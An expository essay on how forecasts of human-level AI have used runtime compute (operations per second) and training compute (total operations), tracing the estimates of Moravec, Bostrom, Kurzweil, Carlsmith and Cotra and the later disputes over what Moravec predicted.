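# Runtime Compute and Training Compute in Forecasts of Machine Intelligence

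## Operations per second and total operations

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used the growth of computing power to predict when machines will match human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second, then extrapolated the speed of computers to find the year when a machine would perform as many. After deep learning became the main approach to AI in the 2010s, forecasters focused more on the total number of operations used to train a model. People call both numbers "compute", which makes it easy to miss that a forecast can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

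### A rate and a total

A pump's flow, in litres per second, determines whether it can supply a fire hose. Filling a reservoir depends on the total litres pumped, so even a weak pump can do it if it runs for long enough.

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total number of operations, as litres measure an amount of water, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the rate, as litres per second measure flow. The totals are so large that Our World in Data (2025) reports them in petaFLOP, or quadrillions (10^15) of operations. Differences between powers of ten are easy to misjudge because numbers like 10^24 and 10^26 look close, although the second is a hundred times the first.

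Moravec and his contemporaries measured computing speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching a number from memory, so instructions do not convert exactly to FLOP. The mismatch hardly matters for estimates that could be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) assigns the brain 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, which can be read as roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. Moravec also used "ops", a word that does not show whether a figure is a rate or a total. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later account of his own forecasts, gives a billion ops for the retina's edge and motion detection. This is a rate, the same 1,000 MIPS that he gives for the retina elsewhere.

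In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) concentrates on FLOP/s but warns that memory, and the speed of moving data in and out of it, can limit a computer more than its arithmetic speed does. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connection strengths in his brain simulation and so had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A claim that some number of FLOP/s is enough therefore assumes that the computer also has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

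### Training a network and running it

In ordinary programming, a person writes out the steps. This works well for searching a database but poorly for telling photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, because nobody can state the rules. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses this contrast to explain the alternative of training a neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function, loosely modelled on connected nerve cells, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters begin at random values, so the network's answers are worthless at first.

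Training changes the parameters in small steps. The computer runs an example through the network (a forward pass), compares the network's answer with the correct one, and works back through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (a backward pass). It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats the cycle over a very large number of examples. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train the model first to predict the next token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, processed 300 billion tokens in training, a figure that Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*,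 takes from its developers.

Training compute is the total number of operations, in FLOP, used to adjust a model before it is deployed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides current training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, rewards for good results teach it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The total usually covers only the final version of a model and leaves out the developer's failed runs and preliminary experiments, so it understates the compute needed to work out how to build the model.

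Runtime compute, often called inference compute, is the rate of operations that a program needs while it is running, in FLOP/s. For a language model, it is roughly the operations per token multiplied by the tokens per second. The same model can run at different speeds, depending on the hardware and on what its operator wants, so a comparison with a brain has to fix the speed. Cotra does this with the "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much material as a person would in one second. Epoch AI's summary of her work describes a model that runs on a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, while a person reads three or four. That model uses no more compute per subjective second than the brain does.

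Training a model can take far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Training takes more because it involves running the system over and over. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, for example, played about five million games during training.

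Using so much compute for training is practical because the training has to be done only once. Everything a trained network has learned is in the values of its parameters, which are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and the copy immediately works as well as the original. Each copy needs its own runtime compute, but no further training compute. Moravec wrote in 1998 that each customer's copy of a speech-recognition program is "born" fully educated. Human children, by contrast, each have to learn from the beginning. Cotra builds her whole forecast around copying. She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she estimates the cost of training a single model that, running in many copies everywhere, would bring about a change like the industrial revolution. She calls this transformative AI, the "TAI" of her title. The number of copies can be very large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch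 Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming that they run on cheap models.

### The brain's counterparts

The brain's operations per second are naturally compared with runtime compute, which is also a rate. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could match what a human brain can do, given the right program. He finds values from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and puts less than a 10% chance on the requirement exceeding 10^21. He assumes that a computer performing enough floating-point arithmetic could do the same tasks as the brain, but not that neurons do anything resembling such arithmetic. His figure is not a minimum, since a more efficient program might need less. A brain-speed forecast estimates the year when computers will reach a figure of this kind.

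The biological counterpart to training compute is a total number of operations, which depends on what counts as the brain's training. One candidate is everything a brain computes between birth and adulthood. But a newborn's brain is hardly a network with random parameters, because natural selection shaped it over hundreds of millions of years. Someone who thinks this inheritance accounts for most of what a brain can do will also want to count the activity of all the nervous systems in our ancestry. Cotra's rough figures, before any adjustment, are 10^24 FLOP for the lifetime and 10^41 FLOP for evolution.

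Forecasters call quantities like these biological anchors. An anchor is a number estimated from biology that forecasters use as a first guess at the compute human-level AI requires, then adjust based on other evidence. The lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor use the two totals directly as guesses at training compute. To get a neural network anchor, forecasters start from the brain's rate, assume an artificial network with about that runtime compute, and estimate the compute needed to train it based on networks people have already built. The resulting total doesn't correspond to anything in biology.

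### Two machines

A machine can perform more operations per second than another but fewer in total. Suppose that a program needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run at brain speed, and that a laboratory can have one of two machines. One runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, and the other runs at a hundredth of that speed for a year. Both have all the memory they need and never sit idle.

| | Fast machine | Slow machine |
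|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Time available | 1 day (86,400 seconds) | 1 year (about 31.5 million seconds) |
| Total operations | about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Time for one second of a brain-speed program | 1 second | 100 seconds |

Only the fast machine can run the brain-speed program at a human pace. A reply that takes a person ten seconds to think of would take the slow machine nearly 17 minutes, which is too slow for a robot crossing a road. But the slow machine can do more training, because it runs for a year and the fast one runs for only a day. It matches the fast machine's total after 100 days and performs over three and a half times as many operations by the end of the year. If a network takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, the slow machine finishes in under eight months, while the fast one completes less than half of the training in its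 day.

A laboratory could therefore own a machine that can run a mind but be unable to create that mind, or it could train a program that it cannot run at a useful speed. A forecaster who knows only the hardware's speed cannot tell which situation the laboratory is in.

Developers do the same calculation for real hardware, but they have to allow for the time chips spend waiting for data. Epoch AI gives the example of iGPT-L, a 2020 OpenAI image model that took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on V100s. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If the chips achieved 30% of that, training took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 2,500 chip-days could mean 2,500 chips working for one day or 25 chips working for a hundred days. The number of operations per second would be a hundred times higher in the first case, but the training compute would be the same.

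Developers have limited time to train a model, so the total number of operations affects how many they must perform per second. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays New York Times figures that put the training of OpenAI's GPT-1, in 2018, at 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10^19) and that of GPT-6 Astra, in 2026, at nearly an octillion (10^27). A machine running at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would take five hours to perform the GPT-1 total and about 30,000 years to perform the GPT-6 Astra total. To finish training GPT-6 Astra in a hundred days, a developer must sustain around 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined speed of about a hundred thousand such machines.

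### Which quantity set the pace

Moravec wrote, in a chapter posted on his university's site as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". Hardly anyone who forecasts AI today would dispute this, but forecasters disagree about which computing power matters. Moravec meant the power to run a mind, and he expected cheap machines to have it in the 2020s. The objection, as Carlsmith puts it for machine learning, is that hardware to run an AI system isn't enough, because somebody also needs the hardware to train it. Critics had long said that fast computers are no use without the right software. Training lets forecasters express that complaint as an amount of computation and data, since it turns these into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

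Evidence from the last few years favours the view that training compute sets the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of at the time, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But total operations alone do not determine how good a model is. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post on figures from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that, since this covers only "most" of the models, the largest ones may have used more. Even so, Anthropic says the models within that limit include some that advanced the state of the art, so better methods must have produced some of the gains that would otherwise have required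 more operations.

The early forecasters predicted when computers would match the brain's operations per second, a measure of runtime compute, while progress in modern AI has followed training compute more closely. Yet machines did begin to do much of what Moravec had in mind in the decade he named. He may have been lucky, or the two quantities may be linked closely enough that a forecast of one worked as a forecast of the other, since a larger network needs more compute both to run and to train.

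## The brain-speed forecasts

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom named dates decades apart, but they all used the same argument:

1. A human brain performs B operations per second.
2. A computer that performs B operations per second can match human performance, given efficient programs.
3. Computers will reach B, at price P, in year Y.
4. Programmers will produce the programs soon after they have the hardware.

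If all of this holds, machines reach human level soon after year Y. Most of the debate has been about B, although large errors in it have a limited effect on the date. Computers in the 1990s doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months, so a forecaster who put B ten times too low would name a date three to five years too early. A tenfold change in the assumed price of the computer moves the date just as far, and the forecasters disagreed more about price than about B. Some based their dates on a $1,000 home computer, others on a supercomputer costing nearly $100 million. They had the least evidence for their guesses about how soon the programs would follow, since nobody had a growth curve for that.

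### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job robot programs could already do. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye. It holds about 100 million neurons and reports to the brain through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in light, over space or time, in one small patch of the image. Moravec counted this as a million detections of edges and motion, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes

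1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He then scaled up by volume. The brain fills 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he took to be 100,000 times the size of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain is 30,000 times as large as that, so the multiplier is on the high side by a factor of about three, but hardware improves by that much in only about two years.

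B is the power a computer needs to produce the same output, not a count of what neurons do, so it combines the claim about the brain with the claim about efficient programs. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 per second for each, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He meant programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each neuron. He allowed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. That comes to 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, about the ratio computers had kept throughout their history.

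Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed had risen over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls first comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, in the 1970s, and getting 10^12 per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He repeated this figure in *The Universal Robot* (1991), equating it with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate to 10^14 because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

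Moravec also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower effectively to chess, in which case the two should have been about equal, as they nearly were. The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If it was one thousandth, the same reasoning would put the brain at 3 billion MIPS.

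In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), an exchange in the journal that published the calculation, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and regular, and it has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume, because the tissues differ. He wrote that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. He had this backwards, since a smaller multiplier gives a smaller estimate for the brain. His own estimate was still higher than Moravec's, at 10^16 operations per second, based on 10^14 links between columns of cortical neurons, each carrying 100 spikes a second.

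Moravec defended scaling by volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same material and energy. He agreed that the retina is untypical but thought the bias could go either way. Because the retina must be thin and vision matters so much, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into most tissue, which would make 10^14 too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, and evolution may have found better designs there, which would make the estimate too low. These arguments don't reduce the uncertainty. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

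Moravec had a stronger answer for another respondent, Paul Hughes, who suggested that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside each neuron, might also compute and raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that the retina's output is edges and motion at a million points, whatever happens inside its cells, and that a 1,000 MIPS computer can produce that output. An estimate based on imitating a whole piece of tissue already includes any mechanism that contributes to the tissue's output.

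### Counting signals

Forecasters can also estimate the brain's speed by counting its signals. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value was unlikely to be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. For the lower end of his range, he adopted Moravec's 10^14. He saw no reason to think that the cortex is less redundant than the retina, since evolution has presumably optimised the retina further for its simpler task.

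The high estimate is a thousand times the low one because it assumes simulating every neuron, while the low one assumes replacing each thousand-neuron module with something that needs less computation. Bostrom noted that engineers might have to build a whole brain before they could learn to make such replacements. If so, the first human-equivalent AI might need far more than 10^14, even if later ones don't. In a 2005 postscript he reported that a functional imitation of the early stages of hearing had also implied about 10^14 for the whole brain. Simulating the brain in the detail planned by the Blue Brain project, which set out to model cortical neurons with their ion channels, would take about 2 × 10^19.

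In Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, the AI writer J. Storrs Hall compares the rival estimates. He gives Kurzweil's as 10^16 and attributes it to Kurzweil's view that engineers will have to copy the circuits of real brains at a fairly low level. Hall's own calculation gives the same number. He multiplies up to 10^11 neurons by up to 10^4 connections each and up to 100 firings a second to get 10^17, then cuts this to 10^16 because all three figures are maximums and the brain doesn't always run at full speed. At the other extreme, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, insisted that existing computers were powerful enough. Hall translates this into 10^11, the speed of a top personal computer in 2007.

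Carlsmith's 2020 review covers both methods, scaling up from part of the brain and counting signals. His plausible range runs from Moravec's 1988 figure to Bostrom's upper bound, so the range was no narrower after three decades of neuroscience. His figure of 10^15 is ten times Moravec's later estimate and a tenth of Kurzweil's.

### The price of the machine

Bostrom and Moravec both used 10^14 operations per second, but Bostrom expected computers to reach it between 2004 and 2008 and Moravec expected it in the 2020s. The dates differ because the two forecasts assumed machines of different prices. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second and was about six doublings, or six to nine years, short of 10^14. His upper figure is a thousand times higher, which takes ten more doublings and moves the range to between 2015 and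 2024. He allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get exclusive use of such machines, and he didn't trust Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, for more than about fifteen years ahead. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) kept the same range of figures but extrapolated from IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer with a slower, two-year doubling, by which the best supercomputer would reach the upper figure before 2019.

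Moravec wanted to know when an ordinary computer would be fast enough to do the job of a brain. In *Power and Presence*, for the book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Power per dollar had at first risen a thousandfold every twenty years, and by the end it was rising that much every ten. In 2000 he estimated that personal computers were a million times too weak to match a brain. Closing that gap would take twenty doublings, which is twenty years at the pace of the 1990s or thirty at the pace of the 1980s.

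Moravec had an economic reason for waiting. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's speed, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and their owners needed them for physical simulations that cheaper machines couldn't run. Moravec wrote that nobody would tie up such a machine to produce one artificial human when millions of natural ones were available at low cost. Humanlike machines would pay only once they cost less than humans, which he took to mean a "brain" for about $1,000.

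*Mind Children* already included both prices. It forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. A ten-thousandfold fall in price over twenty years means that the price halves every 18 months, so the choice of machine accounts for the whole gap between the two dates. In his 2004 account of the forecast, Moravec gave the price of the machine of "about 2020 or 2030" as $10,000 rather than $1,000. He also explained that his tenfold increase in B hardly affected the date because new data showed that computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed in 1988.

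| Forecaster | Operations per second | Machine | Hardware date | Date for human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A project costing a few billion dollars | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme | None |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | None for this machine |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | About 2028 |
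| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s | About 2040, in a later article |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower figure | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | No single date |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper figure | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | No single date |
| Kurzweil, as reported by Hall | 10^16 | Cheap computer | Late 2020s, by Hall's extrapolation | 2029 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 (10^13 to 10^17 plausible) | None | None | None |

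Two of the 1998 respondents questioned waiting for computers to get cheaper. One of them, David Villa, thought $20 million would be well spent if it proved that human-level AI was possible, and pointed out that a little more money might buy a machine above human level, which could then help design its successors. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that hardly anyone with that much money expected AI to repay it. He was happy to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" because computer power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with spending.

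The economist Robin Hanson asked why not fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers, if computing power set the pace of progress. Moravec worked through the suggestion with a simple model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. They reach that level in year 20. If the same budget pays for only ten researchers, each with a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Still, by his own estimate, a rich enough sponsor could have the hardware years before a $1,000 machine was powerful enough. His date for human-level AI therefore depended on a guess about what people would pay for, and studying the brain could not settle that question.

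Unexpected hardware could also bring the date forward. In 2007, Hall published a prediction that $1,000 machines on Moravec's scale would arrive around 2020. Two years later, he wrote that graphics processors had already put one within reach of a hobbyist. All these dates assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a repost of his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *Singularity* book, identifies Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's case for machines that surpass human reasoning.

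### Why programs would follow

Moravec's evidence that programs keep up with hardware came from the history of his own field. From 1960 to 1990 computers became much cheaper, but AI laboratories also had less to spend on each one, going from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Nearly all of these ran at about 1 MIPS, and progress was poor throughout. After 1990 the power available to a single program climbed, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots that could not reliably cross a room before were soon driving across the country. According to Moravec, a 1 MIPS computer can track a white line, a 100 MIPS computer can follow a road, and finding objects in a cluttered scene takes about 10,000 MIPS. He also expected learning to take over more of the programming as computers became more powerful.

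Hanson noticed that the examples came from vision, speech and chess, fields that many AI researchers had long avoided because they thought processor speed limited progress. These researchers had instead chosen fields where they thought their programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not help much in those fields.

Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, offered the Fifth Generation project as a historical counterexample. The project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and not much had come of it. Duch argued that both speed and the right structure are necessary, and that the structure is fairly simple to supply for chess but much harder for everyday thinking. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a person's, whereas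 the computers of early AI had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. The comparison explains well why AI had failed on 1 MIPS machines, but Duch had already granted that speed is necessary, and the comparison does not show that a machine with 10^14 operations per second would succeed.

Moravec argued that evolution had reached human intelligence through small steps, each useful in itself, and that engineers could follow the same path. He described four generations of robots: lizardlike ones with 5,000 MIPS, perhaps by 2010, then mouselike with 100,000, monkeylike with 5 million and humanlike with 100 million. Each generation would earn enough to pay for work on the next. Under this plan, the programs would arrive later than the hardware. He expected home computers to have the necessary hardware before 2030, but in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2040 for a freely moving machine with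 human intellectual abilities.

Bostrom expected the software and the hardware to arrive at about the same time. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to imitate them. In 2008 he added that he saw a less than even chance of superintelligence by 2033, meaning a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field.

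### What Moravec predicted for 2010

Some later writers say Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, which would make his forecast a clear failure. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, criticizes forecasts like these in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which he wrote as an invented conversation. It opens in 1988 with Moravec announcing strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts", because supercomputers will by then perform the brain's 10^13 operations per second. A 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, excerpted in the wiki entry *Hans Moravec*, repeats the date as fact.

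Several readers objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue. The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed to the 1998 paper, in which Moravec expects cheap hardware in the 2020s and treats it as a precondition for the research, without saying how long the research will take. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec had had ten years to watch his first prediction look less likely, and might have changed it. That reply would be fair if the 1988 book gave 2010 as the date for AI, but the sentence that seems to be the origin of this claim gives 2010 as the date for the $10 million supercomputer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted the sentence, which begins "If this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century". He took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

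The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo then skimmed *Mind Children*. He found predictions that personal computers would have human-equivalent computing power in forty years and that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty, but no earlier or more precise date for AI. Other accounts of the book give a similar timeline. According to a description on the Social Science Research Council's site, the book predicts that machines will equal humans in reasoning, perception and action within forty years. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on a new interview with Moravec, describes the book's chart, in which the rising line of machine power crosses the flat line of human power after about forty years, or around 2028 if counted from 1988.

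So 2010 was Moravec's date for the hardware, and he did not expect anyone to devote that machine to AI. The confusion is understandable, because he had once hoped that a supercomputer would be used this way. In the late 1970s he thought that an effort on the scale of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce one with the necessary power in about twenty years. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, even this seemed unlikely to him by the mid-1980s, and he wrote the book after giving up that hope. Correcting the date does not answer Yudkowsky's main objection, that the computing power AI requires depends on how much people know about building it.

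The forty-year forecast is less clear than the 2010 one. One commenter read "Human equivalence in 40 years" as a date for intelligent machines, while Kokotajlo read it as a date for the computing power. In 1988 Moravec put the two dates so close together that the difference hardly mattered. In his later writings they are ten years or more apart, and *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) uses the later date, roughly 2040, for human-level AI. According to Huxiu, Moravec said in 2026 that AI was broadly on track and would not take long.

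## What the early forecasters said about learning

A brain-speed forecast estimates when hardware will be able to run a mind, but modern AI systems take far more computation to train than to run. In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, a character called OpenPhil accuses Moravec and his contemporaries of forgetting about training. The character represents Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Cotra wrote her forecast. OpenPhil calls Moravec's figure a "vast underestimate" because it leaves out the computation needed to train a brainlike system, and suggests that Moravec may have missed such an obvious gap because he wanted to believe his answer.

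Yudkowsky invented both sides of the conversation. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied publicly that his organisation did not think Moravec's forecast had been foreseeably silly. He wrote that if he or Cotra had argued with Moravec in 1990, they would have named a somewhat later date, but only because they are generally cautious about bold claims. They would have lacked the information to make estimates like those of 2020. Karnofsky called the forecast impressively good for a technology that had no roadmap. He was comparing the dialogue's dates for Moravec, 2010 to 2020, with his own median of about 2060. Moravec's actual date for human-level machines, about 2028, is closer to that median.

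### The hindsight dispute

Yudkowsky replies to his imagined critic that the gap looks obvious only to people who have never known any AI but deep learning. When Moravec was writing, programmers got a machine to play chess by writing a search program and running it. They might play many trial games to adjust the value of a knight against a bishop, but that was a small part of the work. Neural networks could have only a few layers, because in deeper ones the signals indicating which way to change each parameter shrank to nothing or grew out of control as they passed back through the layers.

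Even researchers who believed in learning from large amounts of data had little use for a huge training run. Yudkowsky's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest launched in 2006 that offered a million dollars for better predictions of how customers would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the answers of 107 models from about half a dozen families. A developer today would ask why the team didn't use the same computation on one larger model. According to Yudkowsky, nobody in 2007 had a standard way to get better results by using much more computation.

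He concludes that a separate training phase, with thousands, millions or billions of times the computation of ordinary use, began to seem necessary only after deep learning became the dominant approach. He recalls that in 1999 he expected AI systems to learn a great deal, but to learn while thinking.

This is a good explanation of why nobody in the 1990s planned for training runs of today's size, but a weaker one of what people could imagine, because Moravec had described a separate training phase by 1998.

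### Moravec's factory computer

Moravec had seen learning replace hand-written rules in several fields. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition also moved toward learning. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II, demonstrated in 1992, used word detectors generated automatically from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

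Moravec attributed the shift toward learning to the size of the programs. People can write a few hundred thousand bytes by hand, but robot programs had grown to tens of millions of bytes, and most of their content came from examples. He saw a similar difference in animals. An insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of all its 100,000 neurons. The human genome, with a few billion bits, is too small to do this for 100 billion neurons, so experience has to shape the rest.

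Moravec thought that "decoupling training from use" would let robots "do more with less", because a trained program can be copied. Big computers at the factory, perhaps supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as any machine that would fit in a robot, would process large training sets under human supervision. The factory would distil the results into efficient programs and "arrays of settings", now called parameters, then copy them into huge numbers of robots with modest processors.

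He gave no total for the factory's work. One can be reconstructed by supposing that the robot's own computer matches his estimate for the brain and that the factory trains for a year:

10^14 operations per second × 1,000 = 10^17 operations per second

10^17 operations per second × 31.5 million seconds = about 3 × 10^24 operations

The training time of one year is a guess, prompted by Moravec's remark that the speech and text programs of his day took months or years to train. Three months would give 8 × 10^23 operations, and three years would give nearly 10^25. The factor of 1,000 is also uncertain, since Moravec put "maybe" in front of it. The calculation counts each instruction as one FLOP and assumes that the supercomputer runs continuously.

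Even so, the reconstruction is a problem for both sides of the dialogue. The robot's own computer would need a thousand years to perform as many operations as the factory did in one year, so training would take about 30 billion times as much computation as one second of use. Yudkowsky says that people came to accept ratios like this only after deep learning, but this one follows from a plan published in 1998. His imagined critic is also wrong to say that Moravec neglected training. The total is small by current standards, however, since training Grok 4 took about 160 times as much computation.

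Adding the factory to Moravec's forecast would hardly have changed his dates. In a model he later wrote out for Hanson, he assumed that a computer's power rises in proportion to its price. If so, by the time $1,000 buys a robot's brain, a million dollars buys the factory machine to train it, a modest expense for a company planning to sell many robots. The machine would also have been technically feasible, since Bostrom's extrapolation had the best supercomputers reaching 10^17 operations per second between 2015 and 2024.

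All of this depends on the factor of 1,000, for which Moravec gave no argument. The 10^20 FLOP/s needed to train GPT-6 Astra in a hundred days is a million times Moravec's figure for the brain. At his prices, a machine that fast would cost a billion dollars in the year when a robot's brain cost $1,000, and its price would take another 10 to 15 years to fall to a million dollars. A forecaster who expected to need such a machine would have had to ask who would pay for it and when, but Moravec's guess of 1,000 was small enough that he didn't have to.

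His own experience of large training runs may have influenced the guess. He told Hanson that he had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks over holidays, when his colleagues were away. He couldn't use the workstations to control a robot in term time because people complained that their computers had slowed down. If each workstation was as fast as the 20-MIPS machine on his desk in 1992, a holiday run came to around 10^15 instructions. Training GPT-1 took over 10,000 times as many operations.

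### Hanson asks for a count of trials

In March 1998, Hanson asked Moravec why supercomputers should not go to a few researchers, which made Moravec say more about what it would take to find the right program. Moravec first answered that giving all the field's machines to 1% of its laboratories would multiply their computing power by a hundred, a lead of about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that this was still worthwhile by Moravec's own logic, because a hundredth of the researchers with a tenth of the money would each have ten times as much as before.

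Moravec had said that human intuition requires both trillions of operations per second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge." Hanson pressed him on whether he agreed that acquiring this knowledge might not speed up with the hardware. Moravec partly agreed. He said that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers 10^14 operations per second overnight, and that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for this work. The two men discussed data as a possible limit on progress, but neither estimated how much a humanlike machine would need.

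Moravec then set out his model of a fixed budget split between researchers and computers, which included two cases between 1,000 researchers and ten.

| Researchers | Computing power for each, compared with a workstation | Year when the hardware is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | about 100 | 14 |

In Moravec's model, the hardware is ready when one researcher's computer can run the finished AI. The model leaves out training compute because Moravec measured the work of developing the AI in researchers and years. People do that work by trial and error, and the only question is whether the remaining researchers can make all the necessary discoveries in time.

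Moravec thought the search was manageable. He argued that evolution had produced natural intelligence with no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including all the failures, and that engineers had already covered much of the same ground. An experiment presumably means the life of one animal. Converting the number of experiments into a number of operations would require an estimate of how much each animal's nervous system computed, which later forecasters supplied. Moravec also thought that information technology was repeating the evolution of nervous systems about ten million times faster than nature had, because hundreds of thousands of people were contributing. In his view, many of the advances depended on luck, and ten researchers would have too few "lottery tickets".

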